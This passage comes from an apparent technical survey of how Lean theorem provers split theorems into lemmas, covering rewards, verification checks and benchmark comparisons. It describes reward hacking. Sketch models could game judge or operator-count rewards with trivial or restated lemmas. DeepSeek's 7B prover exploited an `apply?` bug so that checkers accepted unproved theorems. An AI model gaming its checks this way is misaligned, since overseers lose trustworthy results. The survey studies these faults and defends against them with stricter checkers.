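| No lemmas, reinforcement | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Lemmas, supervised | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Lemmas, reinforcement | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

On the main AFP test, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model with lemmas by 4.7 points. But with supervised training alone, that model scored 2.6 points below the one without lemmas, so the net gain over supervised training without lemmas was 2.1 points. On AFP 2023, which contains about 2,000 newer theorems, the net gain was 0.1 points, or about two theorems. Most of the improvement came from theorems whose human proofs needed at most two levels of lemmas.

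On miniF2F, the model failed to propose meaningful lemmas. Dong and colleagues suggest that problems at this level typically don't need hierarchical decomposition. That explanation looks weaker now that Hilbert has split and proved the AMC problem that DeepSeek's largest prover failed to solve in more than 8,000 attempts. The library theorems in the training data also differed greatly from contest problems.

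*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* reports a more favorable result. Training with lemma-based proofs got past plateaus in reinforcement learning, partly because the lemmas supplied new training problems.

### A judge's score as the reward

ByteDance's researchers took the prover out of the reward altogether. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the sketch model receives a theorem with an informal proof and writes a Lean sketch. Its reward is

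R = +1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7, and R = −1 otherwise.

Here N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is a score from Lean's check of the sketch, and S_NL is a score from language models. A good sketch can therefore get the full reward even if no available prover could fill its gaps.

If the language model that checks the lemmas judges even one of them false, S_NL is −1. A second prompt then asks for an assessment of the sketch as a whole. The judge must reject a sketch if any of these apply:

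- Its strategy contradicts the informal proof.
- It hides the assembly inside another lemma that has the theorem's own goal.
- A lemma is false, including when only a junk value makes it false.
- A lemma uses variables or assumptions that it doesn't state.
- A lemma is trivial.
- A lemma repeats one of its hypotheses, or restates the theorem's whole goal without simplifying it.

A sketch that passes gets two scores from 0 to 10. The score for structural alignment measures how closely its lemmas match an ideal plan that the judge writes beforehand. A sketch scores 3 to 5 for splitting the theorem into its main logical parts, and 8 to 10 for isolating the central mathematical steps. The score for lemma value is 0 or 1 if the lemmas lack context or are as hard as the theorem, 3 to 5 if they barely reduce the difficulty, and 8 to 10 if they are concrete problems that a prover could solve.

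The prompt first gives the two scores equal weight, but its final formula uses 0.4 for alignment and 0.6 for value, before the penalty for unused lemmas. The threshold of 0.7 presumably corresponds to 7 out of 10. A sketch that scores 10 for alignment and 5 for value would then just pass, even though its lemmas may barely reduce the difficulty. If the judge recognizes that the lemmas are as hard as the theorem, the value score is at most 1 and the total at most 4.6, so the sketch fails.

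### Meeting the count without helping

The minimum of three lemmas does little to guarantee a useful split. This sketch of the familiar inequality has three:

```lean
lemma halve (x : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ 2*x) : 0 ≤ x := by sorry

lemma rearrange (x y : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ x - y) : y ≤ x := by sorry

lemma main_ineq (a b c : ℝ) :
    0 ≤ 2*(a^2 + b^2 + c^2 - (a*b + b*c + c*a)) := by sorry

theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
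    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a :=
  rearrange _ _ (halve _ (main_ineq a b c))
```

All three lemmas are true, the assembly uses each of them, and Lean accepts the file with its usual warning. But the first two are trivial, and the third, `main_ineq`, restates the theorem. Only the judge can reject this sketch, either because the first two lemmas are trivial or because `main_ineq` is no easier than the theorem. A model could make both flaws harder to detect by replacing the trivial lemmas with library theorems that look substantial and disguising the restatement better.

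The count can also penalize good sketches. A theorem that splits naturally into two lemmas gets −1 unless the model adds a third, which encourages padding. The rule about false lemmas, however, discourages sketches with many lemmas. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true lemmas, independently of one another, a sketch with three true lemmas passes 86% of the time and one with ten passes 60%. The safest strategy may therefore be to stay close to the minimum number of lemmas, even when a finer split would make the proof easier.

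*Seed-Prover 1.5* doesn't report that any of these possibilities occurred, and it doesn't compare the sketch model with one trained without this reward. The prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems with eight starts of up to eight rounds each, while the full system solved 580. But the full system also used informal proofs, repeated splitting and a larger search, so the difference doesn't measure the reward's contribution.

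The Chinese company Meituan trained the 560-billion-parameter prover in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) on sketches that had passed a much weaker filter. Its developers kept a sketch if it compiled with `sorry` and left the theorem's statement unchanged, so the sketch above would pass. They added defenses against reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task), but the examples they give are altered theorems and invented axioms, not useless lemmas.

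### Counting operators instead of asking a judge

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge with a formula. Its 8-billion-parameter model proves in Lean that programs meet their specifications. In the paper's main example, a function must return the one number that occurs only once in a list where every other number occurs twice.

The score for splitting a goal G into lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ is S = v × r. The factor v is 1 if Lean accepts the assembly and a random test called quickcheck finds no counterexample to any lemma. Otherwise, v is 0. The factor r measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal:

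d̄ = T × log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T))

r = max(1 − d̄/d(G), 0)

Here d is the number of logical and program operators, such as "for all", "and", addition and list functions, in a statement. The quantity d̄ is a smoothed maximum, so the lemma with the most operators has the most influence, and T controls how much the other lemmas count.

In the example, the goal has 18 operators and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T set to 1 for illustration, d̄ is about 8.3 and r is about 0.54. Ten lemmas with 8 operators each would give an r of about 0.43, so splitting a goal into many small lemmas reduces the score only slightly. A sketch with two trivial lemmas and a copy of the goal scores 0, because d̄ is never smaller than the largest operator count, which here is the goal's own 18.

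The formula provides a useful signal even before the prover succeeds. Eight sketches of an unproved theorem can all have different scores, so GRPO can reinforce some more than others. Scoring them also takes no proof search beyond checking the assembly and running the random tests.

### Simpler statements that are no easier to prove

Fewer operators don't always make a statement easier to prove. Counting each power, arithmetic operation and comparison once, the sum-of-squares inequality has 11 operators. The lemma (a − b)² ≥ 0 has 3, so splitting the theorem into three such lemmas gives an r of about 0.63 if T is again 1. Doubling both sides gives 13 operators and a score of 0. So far the formula gets it right. But the theorem can also be written as

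a(a − b) + b(b − c) + c(c − a) ≥ 0,

which has 9 operators. As a single lemma, this would score 0.18, although it is only a rearrangement of the theorem.

The formula also rewards leaving out necessary hypotheses, because the lemma then has fewer operators and the assembly still works. Only quickcheck can then stop the sketch from scoring well. It tries at most 1,000 random inputs, so it misses about 90% of lemmas that fail for one input in 10,000.

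Li and colleagues tested r on 32 theorems with human-written lemmas. It was positive for 9 of 14 statements about program correctness and 0 for all the others, including ten theorems of pure mathematics from Mathlib. The stronger induction claim in the previous section would also score 0, because replacing the bound of 2 with 2 − 1/n adds two operators. Li and colleagues therefore don't present the formula as a general measure of mathematical decomposition. Using it to reward a mathematical prover would discourage many lemmas that mathematicians use.

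### Training and search with the same score

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash generated the first training examples, 281,000 decompositions and 151,000 lemma proofs. Li and colleagues kept only decompositions with a valid assembly and a positive score. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with S as the reward for decompositions. Lemmas from successful decompositions became new problems to decompose.

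They kept S out of the training for lemma proofs. When they simply combined the two objectives, the graded score for decomposition dominated the sparse 0/1 signal from proofs, and the model stopped getting better at proving. This observed failure differs from writing useless lemmas, because training improved decomposition, which was easy to reward, at the expense of the proofs needed to finish the theorem. To fix this, they had the model imitate successful lemma proofs while it learned decomposition by reinforcement.

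During search, the system repeatedly splits the open goal with the most operators. It accepts each split if Lean verifies the assembly and quickcheck finds no counterexample. Splitting ends after 128 steps, or earlier if another split would leave more than 32 open lemmas. The model then tries to prove the remaining lemmas, revising each proof up to 128 times. The paper describes S as ranking splits during search too, but its pseudocode uses only the operator counts and the two validity checks.

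### Results on program verification

The system proved 265 of 427 program verification tasks, or 62.0%. Quickcheck found counterexamples to another 47, so at most 380 were provable. The best competing prover proved 23.8%, but it had no comparable iterative search. Li and colleagues also warn that the computing budgets were not equal.

Tests on Verina, a set of 189 of these tasks, separate the two jobs:

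| Model that splits the goal | Model that proves the lemmas | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | Gemini-3-Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

Using the trained model instead of GPT-5.2-Pro to split theorems adds 3.8 points when Gemini proves the lemmas and 9.6 points when the trained model proves them. This could mean the model learned to write lemmas suited to its own abilities.

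Reinforcement learning accounts for little of the total. With 32 attempts per problem, it raised the share of problems solved from 66.1% to 68.8%, or five problems, and with fewer attempts it added between 1.1 and 3.2 points. Li and colleagues had resources for only one training run, so they can't say how much of this is chance. The reward score may have contributed more than these figures suggest, because they had already used it to select the examples for fine-tuning.

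They also report that an unnormalized version of the score, in which lower values mean simpler lemmas, predicts which problems the system will prove. In about 90% of randomly chosen pairs of one proved and one unproved Verina problem, the proved one has the lower score. But simple problems tend both to have simple lemmas and to be easier to prove. A stronger test would compare different splits of the same theorem.

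Training lowered the average of this unnormalized score by 25% to 34% on the three benchmarks. The paper doesn't make clear what the starting point was. If it was the model just before reinforcement learning, the lemmas became much simpler by this score while the proof rate barely rose. In that case, the model may have learned to reduce operator counts without making the lemmas much easier to prove, or the remaining lemmas may have been too hard for the prover. The paper doesn't report a test that would distinguish between these explanations.

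Even after training, 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark, contained at least one lemma that quickcheck refuted. Li and colleagues don't report whether the reward made false lemmas more or less common.

### Grading a subgoal by the solver's predictions

A judge's opinion and an operator count don't directly measure how hard a lemma is for the prover that has to prove it. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a way to measure a subgoal's difficulty for the solver in program synthesis, where a system writes a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. One model proposes a subgoal, and a second model, kept unchanged during training, writes code to reach it. The reward is higher if the subgoal makes the second model more likely to produce a program already known to be correct. A subgoal can therefore get partial credit even if the second model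 fails to write the whole program.

A model could exploit this reward by proposing odd subgoals that happen to prompt the right program. Training discourages this by also having the model imitate reference subgoals. The same idea could work in Lean for theorems with known proofs, by measuring how likely the prover is to write each part of the proof when given a lemma. It offers no direct reward on unproved theorems, because there is no correct proof to compare against.

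## Checking that every subgoal was really proved

Training on proved subgoals only works if the program that checks the proofs is reliable, and it wrongly accepted at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs. On 1 May 2025, the day after the model's release, Wang Jingting wrote in the Lean community's public discussion thread that both Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix used the search command `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial without it.

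`apply?` searches the library for theorems that could close the current goal. If it finds only partial matches, it lists them and closes the goal with a hidden `sorry` so that a person can keep working on the rest of the file. Lean normally prints a warning when this happens. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete.

DeepSeek had also released 439 miniF2F proofs. A text search found `apply?` in only one, from the validation half. Its theorem is that n nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n, which follows from the AM-GM inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. If `AMGM` stands for that inequality and `AMGM_at x m` for the same claim about the first m terms of one sequence x, the proof begins like this:

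```lean
have am_gm_inequality : AMGM := by
  have step0 : AMGM := by
    intro x m
    have h₂ : AMGM_at x m := by
      apply?
    exact h₂
```

Each `have` leaves the same problem to the one nested inside it, and the innermost one has no proof. No proof is possible, because the subgoal is false as the model wrote it. For m = 0, the sum is 0 and Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0, while the empty product is 1, so the subgoal becomes 0 ≥ 1. For m ≥ 2, the exponent 1/m is a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, so the subgoal would require any m nonnegative numbers to have an average of at least 1.

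### A theorem that disappeared

Thomas Zhu, another participant, reduced the fault to a "proof" of `False`:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

With Mathlib loaded, Lean 4.9.0 reports neither an error nor a warning here. `Type*` leaves open a universe level (one of the levels into which Lean sorts its types). This would normally cause an error, but the hidden `sorry` suppresses the message. Lean then drops the theorem, so the kernel never checks it. Any later proof that uses `f` fails because the name is undefined. `Cardinal.toNat`, which appears in both Putnam proofs, can leave a universe level open in the same way.

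Lean's kernel never accepted a false theorem. Huajian Xin, a co-author who had left the project before it was finished, said that DeepSeek's previous prover had relied on Lean's warning messages to check proofs and that the new one should use the same mechanism. A check based on those messages can't distinguish a theorem that Lean has silently dropped from one it has proved. Auguste Poiroux's first recheck of the miniF2F proofs had the same weakness and found nothing wrong.

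Participants traced the silent failure to Lean versions up to 4.12.0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) instead says it affected versions before 4.20.0. The later cutoff may reflect a different fault that Zhu found in 4.19.0, where the command for listing axioms could miss a `sorry`.

### Did training teach the trick?

Participants also tried to explain why the model wrote such proofs. Poiroux suggested that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use `apply?` to flood the output with suggestions and hide earlier errors. He then found that the interface returned every message, which ruled this out. Zhu first thought that the combination of `apply?` and an open universe level was a coincidence. He changed his mind because the 7-billion-parameter model kept using `Cardinal.toNat` on problems that didn't need it.

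That is decent evidence that training reinforced the combination, and Xin had seen no `apply?` in the previous prover's output. But only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs used the command. Rute asked why a model that had learned the trick didn't use it everywhere, and Leni Aniva replied that training might have stopped before the model began using it more widely. Nobody in the discussion had the training records needed to settle this.

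Either reinforcement learning or expert iteration could have caused this. In expert iteration, DeepSeek added every accepted proof to the training data, so a faulty check would have reinforced the trick. The extra Putnam solutions came from direct mode, which DeepSeek trained with expert iteration. A model could also have written `apply?` once by chance, since people use it while developing proofs, and repeated it because the check accepted the result.

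Repeated attempts make such a fault more likely to matter on hard subgoals. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 happens to exploit it. On an easy subgoal, the prover will almost always find a valid proof first. On a false subgoal, no valid proof exists, and after 100 attempts the system has about a 10% chance of having accepted an invalid one. Invalid proofs would collect on problems like those DeepSeek chose for its cold start, which the prover couldn't solve whole.

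### DeepSeek's correction and the 13 extra solutions

DeepSeek's researchers did not answer in the thread, but they sent the large model's 49 Putnam solutions to Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark. On 3 June he reported that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify, a strict checker described below. He also found that mistakes in two of the formal statements made them much easier than the original problems. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the total fell to 47 of 657. The `apply?` bug did not cause this drop.

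This is a much better outcome than the first reports suggested. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Launches Prover-V2 Open-Source LLM for Formal Math Proofs* quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, as saying the discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". At that point, the only published examples were the two from the smaller model.

In a revised paper of July 2025, Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the 7-billion-parameter model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and said that the large model's output did not show this behavior. The accepted total for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the large model's 47, which excludes the small model's 13 extra solutions. There is no public count of how many of those 13 were invalid, so the combined total of 62 remains unsupported. If all 13 were invalid, the small model's total in direct mode would fall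 from 23 to 10, close to the 11 it solved in reasoning mode.

The revised release also leaves out the faulty AM-GM proof, and the paper now reports 17 of 18 problems proved in that category of the validation half, down from 18. The paper's table can't show which model wrote the proof. One participant took the lower count as evidence that the large model had written it, because the table lists that model's results. But Ren and colleagues had collected the validation results throughout curriculum training, when the smaller prover did much of the proving.

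*Prover Agent* (2025), which describes a system built around existing provers, adjusts its comparisons to avoid this bug and another in the interface to Lean. It takes DeepSeek's scores from the revised paper and reports new runs of the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2.

### Four checks on an assembled proof

Rute posted a list of recommended checks on 5 May. They catch different faults, and two of the four would have passed the AM-GM proof:

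| Check | AM-GM proof in Lean 4.9.0 | Faults it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the whole file | passes | errors and ordinary uses of `sorry` |
| List the theorem's axioms | fails, theorem unknown | hidden gaps and added axioms |
| Run the kernel again on the compiled file | passes, nothing to check | theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| Compare with a reference statement | fails, theorem missing | missing or altered theorems |

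Recursive provers already compile the whole file after putting the subgoal proofs back into the sketch.

The command `#print axioms` then lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those used in its lemmas, so it exposes a gap in even a deeply nested subgoal. An ordinary Mathlib proof uses at most three axioms. `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient. If `sorryAx` appears, something is unproved. A program that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would miss the AM-GM case, where Lean reports that the theorem doesn't exist. A proof should therefore pass only if the theorem exists and the output lists no axioms beyond the standard three.

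When a participant ran this check on all 439 miniF2F proofs, two failed. One was the AM-GM proof. The other ran out of memory on a laptop but passed on a larger machine, where it needed about 18 GB. Because of memory demands like this, a lab with millions of proofs to test might prefer a weaker check.

A faulty proof can also pass a check that looks for the word `sorry`. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prints a Putnam proof by DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. The proof tries `omega` and `simp_all` on the induction step and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. The file contains no `sorry` and passed a text scan, but its axiom list included `sorryAx`. The proof did not compile without the `apply?` branch.

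The axiom list also shows when a proof uses `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. Anyone relying on such a proof must trust Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel. Compiler bugs have produced proofs of `False`, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding or restricting the tactic. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a Lean flaw outside the kernel that made a false proof look valid. Lean's developers have patched the flaw, and the axiom list reveals it.

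The axiom list can be wrong. The fault that Zhu found in Lean 4.19.0 made the command that lists axioms report none for some theorems that used `sorry`. Lean still gave an error when it compiled them, so a system that both compiled the file and listed the axioms would have caught either fault.

`lean4checker` reads the compiled file and runs Lean's kernel on its contents again to check that every stored theorem went through the kernel. This helps against code that tampers with Lean's record of proved theorems. Catching a mistake in the kernel itself requires a second, independently written kernel, such as Lean4Lean. Trail of Bits calls for more work on such alternatives.

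The last check compares the finished theorem with the one the prover was supposed to prove. SafeVerify takes a reference file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the submitted file. It runs the kernel on the submission, allows only the three standard axioms, and requires a theorem with the same name and statement as the reference. Comparing the text of the statements isn't enough. One participant showed this by redefining the notation `Real.sqrt` to return its input unchanged, which gave the line "2 = Real.sqrt 2" a one-word proof. SafeVerify rejected it because the statement Lean had stored was different from the one in the reference file.

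This risk is greater for provers that write their own lemmas and definitions, such as Seed-Prover, than for those that write only the proof, because text above the theorem can change what the theorem means. The Lean community has since released comparator, a tool that checks submissions against a conservative list of axioms and rejects `native_decide`.

A final check on the theorem also doesn't cover all the training data. A subgoal proved during DeepSeek's curriculum became a training example even if the theorem remained unproved, so its proof might never appear in an assembled file and needs its own check. A contributor to Rute's list advised labs to use the safest available checks during training, despite the extra computation, because repairing a model that has learned from invalid proofs would be harder.

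### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

All four checks assume the formal statement is correct, so the two mistaken Putnam statements would pass all of them. In Lean Zulip (2025), Zhu reported a similar error in a miniF2F test problem. Kimina-Prover had failed to prove the problem, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it by using the error.

DeepSeek's revised paper gives another example, from CombiBench, where the prover exploited contradictory hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe what appears to be the same problem. In that problem, N is the smallest period of an infinite word, and the Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period. No N could satisfy the hypotheses, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

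Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. When a checker finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the denominator isn't zero and reports the statement if it can't. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. These totals aren't error rates, because several versions share the same problems and many of the other findings may be false alarms. Using corrected problems, the researchers found that faults could raise or lower a prover's score, since some make a theorem trivial and others make it impossible to prove.

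### The ProofGate audit

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) applied kernel-level checks to the published proofs of several provers. All 438 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs for miniF2F passed the strict check, which allows only the standard axioms. Of 197 proofs by Kimina-Prover-72B, 186 passed, and the other 11 used `native_decide`. Goedel-Prover-V2's released "proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark statements with `sorry` in place of proofs, so nobody can use them to audit its score.

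DeepSeek's perfect result almost certainly describes the corrected release. The original had 439 proofs, and DeepSeek had removed the AM-GM proof by August 2025, which leaves 438. The audit confirms that the remaining proofs are sound, as the volunteers had found in May 2025. It doesn't estimate how often the model produced invalid proofs during training, and it doesn't cover the smaller model's Putnam solutions.

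Yang and colleagues also report that 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from the miniF2F test half are misaligned, meaning that the formal statement doesn't match the informal problem. This figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from SBERT, a language model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can score their similarity. The score can be high for an implication and its converse, which use the same words and symbols, or for two statements that differ only in one missing hypothesis. It can also be low for a faithful translation that uses unfamiliar Lean notation.

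The rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one based on expert judgments, but the two methods may have flagged different statements. Ospanov and colleagues' figure for miniF2F was more than half, so the rate also depends heavily on what counts as a mismatch. Whatever its true value, the rate measures the quality of the benchmark, because DeepSeek's prover did not write these statements.

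## How much decomposition improves provers

Even with every invalid proof removed, a prover's score doesn't show how much splitting helped. Systems that split theorems usually also make more attempts and use a second model to plan and to write an informal proof. Each of these could raise the score on its own. A fair test would keep the models, the amount of computation and the informal proofs the same, and change only how much the system splits theorems.

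Few comparisons come close to this, and those that do cover only a handful of problems. One of them concerns Delta Prover, which Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection*, built around Gemini 2.5 Pro without any extra training. The table lists it with comparisons for systems from earlier sections:

| System and test | Less splitting | More splitting | What else differs |
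|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, PutnamBench | 201 of 657 | 331 of 657 | more computation |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, PutnamBench | 359 of 660 | 580 of 660 | more computation, two more models, informal proofs |
| Hilbert, miniF2F | 92.6% | 99.2% | a planning model, informal proofs, theorem search |
| Delta Prover, one IMO problem | unsolved after 1,024 calls | solved in about 332 calls | an informal plan |
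| Recursive scaffold, verified code | 46.2% | 69.2% | a step that revises proofs |
| MechMath, four Putnam problems | 3 | 4 | same limit of 128 calls |
| Splitting with a judge, FATE-X | 77 of 100 | 76 of 100 | a judge |

### More lemmas and more computation in Seed-Prover

Seed-Prover solved 201 problems in its light setting and 331 in its medium setting. Both settings write lemmas before the theorem, so 201 is not a score without decomposition. Only the medium setting searches separately for a proof of each leftover lemma, which seems to account for the 130 extra problems.

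The medium setting also uses far more computation than the light one. If a draft has ten unproved lemmas, the medium setting can make 640 attempts at them before it next revises the main proof, while an entire light search is equivalent to at most 256 attempts. More attempts alone would probably have solved some of the extra problems. *Seed-Prover* doesn't report a light run with as much computation as the medium setting, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the lemma search.

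The later version has the same problem, with two more models added. These are its scores beside those of the original system:

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, medium setting | 331 | 35 | 9 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 359 | 57 | 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 580 | 80 | 33 |

The prover alone already works lemma by lemma. The full system adds informal proofs and a larger search as well as repeated splitting, and has a budget of 10 H20-days per problem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* also reports that each doubling of computation adds roughly the same number of solved PutnamBench problems, so a larger budget would raise the score even with the same method.

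In the table, the new prover alone beats the older system's medium setting on all three benchmarks while using much less computation. Better training can therefore replace much of the lemma search, at least on PutnamBench and FATE-H. Better training barely helped on FATE-X, where almost all of the improvement came with the full system. The FATE-X proofs may be too long for one attempt, but the full system also had informal proofs to follow, which may also explain the improvement.

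### Hilbert and the prover inside it

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert on the 244 problems of miniF2F with different limits on the depth of splitting. With no splitting, its prover, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, solves about 75% of them with four attempts per problem. Two levels of splitting raise the score to 98.4% (240 problems), three to about 98.7% (241), and the full system's five levels to 99.2% (242), so the levels beyond the second add only two problems on this benchmark.

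Four attempts make a weak baseline, because the same prover solves 92.2% with 8,192 attempts and 92.6% with 1,024 attempts in which it can correct itself. Hilbert's lead falls from about 24 points to 6.6, or 16 problems, when it is compared with the better of these results. On problems that it had to split, Hilbert made an average of 548 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 391 to the prover, and it could make up to 11,300 calls in all on a hard problem. The budgets are roughly similar if every call counts the same, but a Gemini call that writes a full informal proof isn't equivalent to one attempt by the prover.

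Gemini could also have solved the extra problems itself, since Hilbert lets it write short proofs when the prover fails. Varambally and colleagues tested this by turning that step off, so Gemini still wrote the informal proofs, sketches and subgoal statements, but the prover had to fill every gap. This version needed more levels of splitting but scored nearly as high as the full system. The result is some of the best evidence that splitting itself helps, although the prover still benefits from Gemini's informal proofs.

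A weaker prover gains more from decomposition. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover solves 75.0% in direct mode with 8,192 attempts, and Hilbert solves 98.4% when it uses that prover instead of Goedel's. With four attempts each, the two provers are 13 points apart, but inside Hilbert they differ by only two problems. The gap shrinks partly because there is little room for improvement above 98%. The choice of prover probably also matters less when the lemmas are small.

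The planner matters much more. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, Hilbert scored 90.8% on miniF2F, below what the Goedel prover reaches by itself with enough attempts. On PutnamBench, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems with Gemini but only 88 with gpt-oss. The Goedel prover alone had solved 86 of 644. So decomposition did not raise the percentage of problems solved when the planner was too weak.

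The gap between 88 and 462 probably exaggerates the planner's importance, though. The 462 came from several runs per problem, and Varambally and colleagues did not track the computation used. Successful proofs averaged 5,352 model calls with Gemini and 235 with gpt-oss. The gpt-oss average may be low because it solved only the easier problems, but its search may also have ended sooner.

Theorem search accounts for a small part of Hilbert's score. Without it, Hilbert solved three fewer miniF2F problems with either prover, and with the Goedel prover it needed 862 calls to Gemini instead of 548. Both versions split theorems the same way, so the test measures how much relevant library theorems help a system that already splits.

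### Delta Prover on a single problem

Zhou and colleagues also compared Delta Prover with repeated sampling. With up to 16,384 calls per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 49.1% of miniF2F when it wrote a complete proof from scratch each time, and 95.9% when used inside Delta Prover. The model and the maximum number of calls were the same, so this comparison is fairer than Hilbert's test with four attempts. But Delta Prover both splits theorems and repairs proofs using Lean's error messages, so the 47-point gain is the combined effect of both methods.

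They then tested repair without splitting. With a fixed budget of 1,024 calls, accuracy generally improved as the model spent more of them repairing a proof and fewer starting again. Repair also beat independent sampling at the same budget, and its lead grew as the budget increased. A large share of the 47 points may therefore come from repair, which doesn't require lemmas.

Zhou and colleagues tested splitting on one problem, the first from the 2019 IMO. It asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that

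f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all a and b. The solutions are f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + c for any integer c. Repair alone failed after 1,024 calls. With splitting allowed, the model wrote a sketch with 83 subproblems and solved them in an average of four calls each, or about 332 in total.

Both runs used the same model and repair method, and the run with splitting used fewer calls. The main remaining difference is the informal plan that the model writes before the sketch, and the result might have been different if the repair run had received that plan too. One run on one problem also can't give an average effect, especially since the researchers chose the problem because earlier provers had failed on it. The comparison does show that splitting can save a lot of computation on a suitable problem, as the calculation with separate proof rates predicts.

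### Verified code

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a similar comparison for programs with Lean proofs, with the base model held fixed. The model solved 46.2% of a pilot set with direct repair, in which it revised its attempt using Lean's feedback. It solved 69.2% with the full scaffold, which splits the task recursively and has a separate step for revising proofs.

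These percentages match 6 and 9 out of 13, so if the pilot set had 13 tasks, the gain was only three tasks. The scaffold also includes search tools and a progress evaluator that stops unpromising attempts, so decomposition may not explain the whole gain.

On Verina, a larger set of verification tasks, splitting the whole task and revising the proofs solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Retrying failed tasks usually solves some of them even with the old method, so the new method may account for fewer than seven of these solutions. Early results on tasks from a real cryptography library were weak.

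Yao tested a plain agent on the same kind of problem, giving it access to Lean and a Mathlib search tool and letting it keep working without requiring it to divide proofs into subgoals. With 50 model calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks. This result isn't directly comparable with the 69.2% because the tasks differed from the pilot tasks and the base model may have been stronger. But a scaffold can add at most five percentage points to a baseline that high.

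Yao also built two systems in which a coordinating agent directs a tree search. One branches from partly finished proofs and the other from the full working context of an earlier agent. The version that keeps the context solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks than the plain agent and used fewer tokens. The plain agent did better on the hardest tasks, which Yao attributes to uninterrupted work. These systems don't split theorems into lemmas, but the finding may also apply to methods that do. After an agent has failed on a step 40 times, its context contains a lot of information about why the attempts failed. A new prover that receives only the extracted lemma has to rediscover that information.

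### General agents and untrained splitting

*Maestro*'s test on FATE-X, described earlier, is the clearest case where required splitting didn't help. A system that always split the goals it failed to prove did about as well as a plain coding agent that was free to write its own lemmas. So a strong agent may gain nothing from a program that decides for it when to split.

MerLean-Prover's results are more favorable to an imposed structure. Li and colleagues tested it on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 graduate-level theorems from the company Math, Inc. These are the numbers proved, with a limit of four hours per theorem:

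| System | Proved, of 23 |
|---|---|
| MerLean-Prover | 9 |
| OpenGauss | 8 |
| Aristotle (not validated) | 6 |
| Codex | 5 |
| opencode with Claude Opus | 5 |
| Claude Code | 4 |

MerLean-Prover proved a tenth theorem in 4 hours and 40 minutes. Giving the general coding agents Codex, opencode and Claude Code extra instructions and Lean tools changed their scores by at most two theorems, and did not always raise them. With so few theorems, a difference of one or two could be chance, but nine against four or five is a more substantial lead.

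The comparison doesn't hold computation or the model constant. MerLean-Prover used Claude Opus 4.7, while the other systems' scores come from Math, Inc.'s leaderboard and may involve other model versions. MerLean-Prover's successful proofs cost an average of $118. On the four theorems with known costs for both systems, MerLean-Prover cost $213 in total and OpenGauss cost $56. Math, Inc. makes both OpenGauss and the benchmark.

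MerLean-Prover had no training on decomposed proofs, but its plan is still a list of lemmas. It is therefore evidence against the need for specialized training, but little evidence against splitting theorems into lemmas. How much it splits depends on the theorem. In eight runs, it always used two statements for the De Bruijn–Erdős theorem, the theorem itself and one helper, but an average of 16 for the Banach–Stone theorem.

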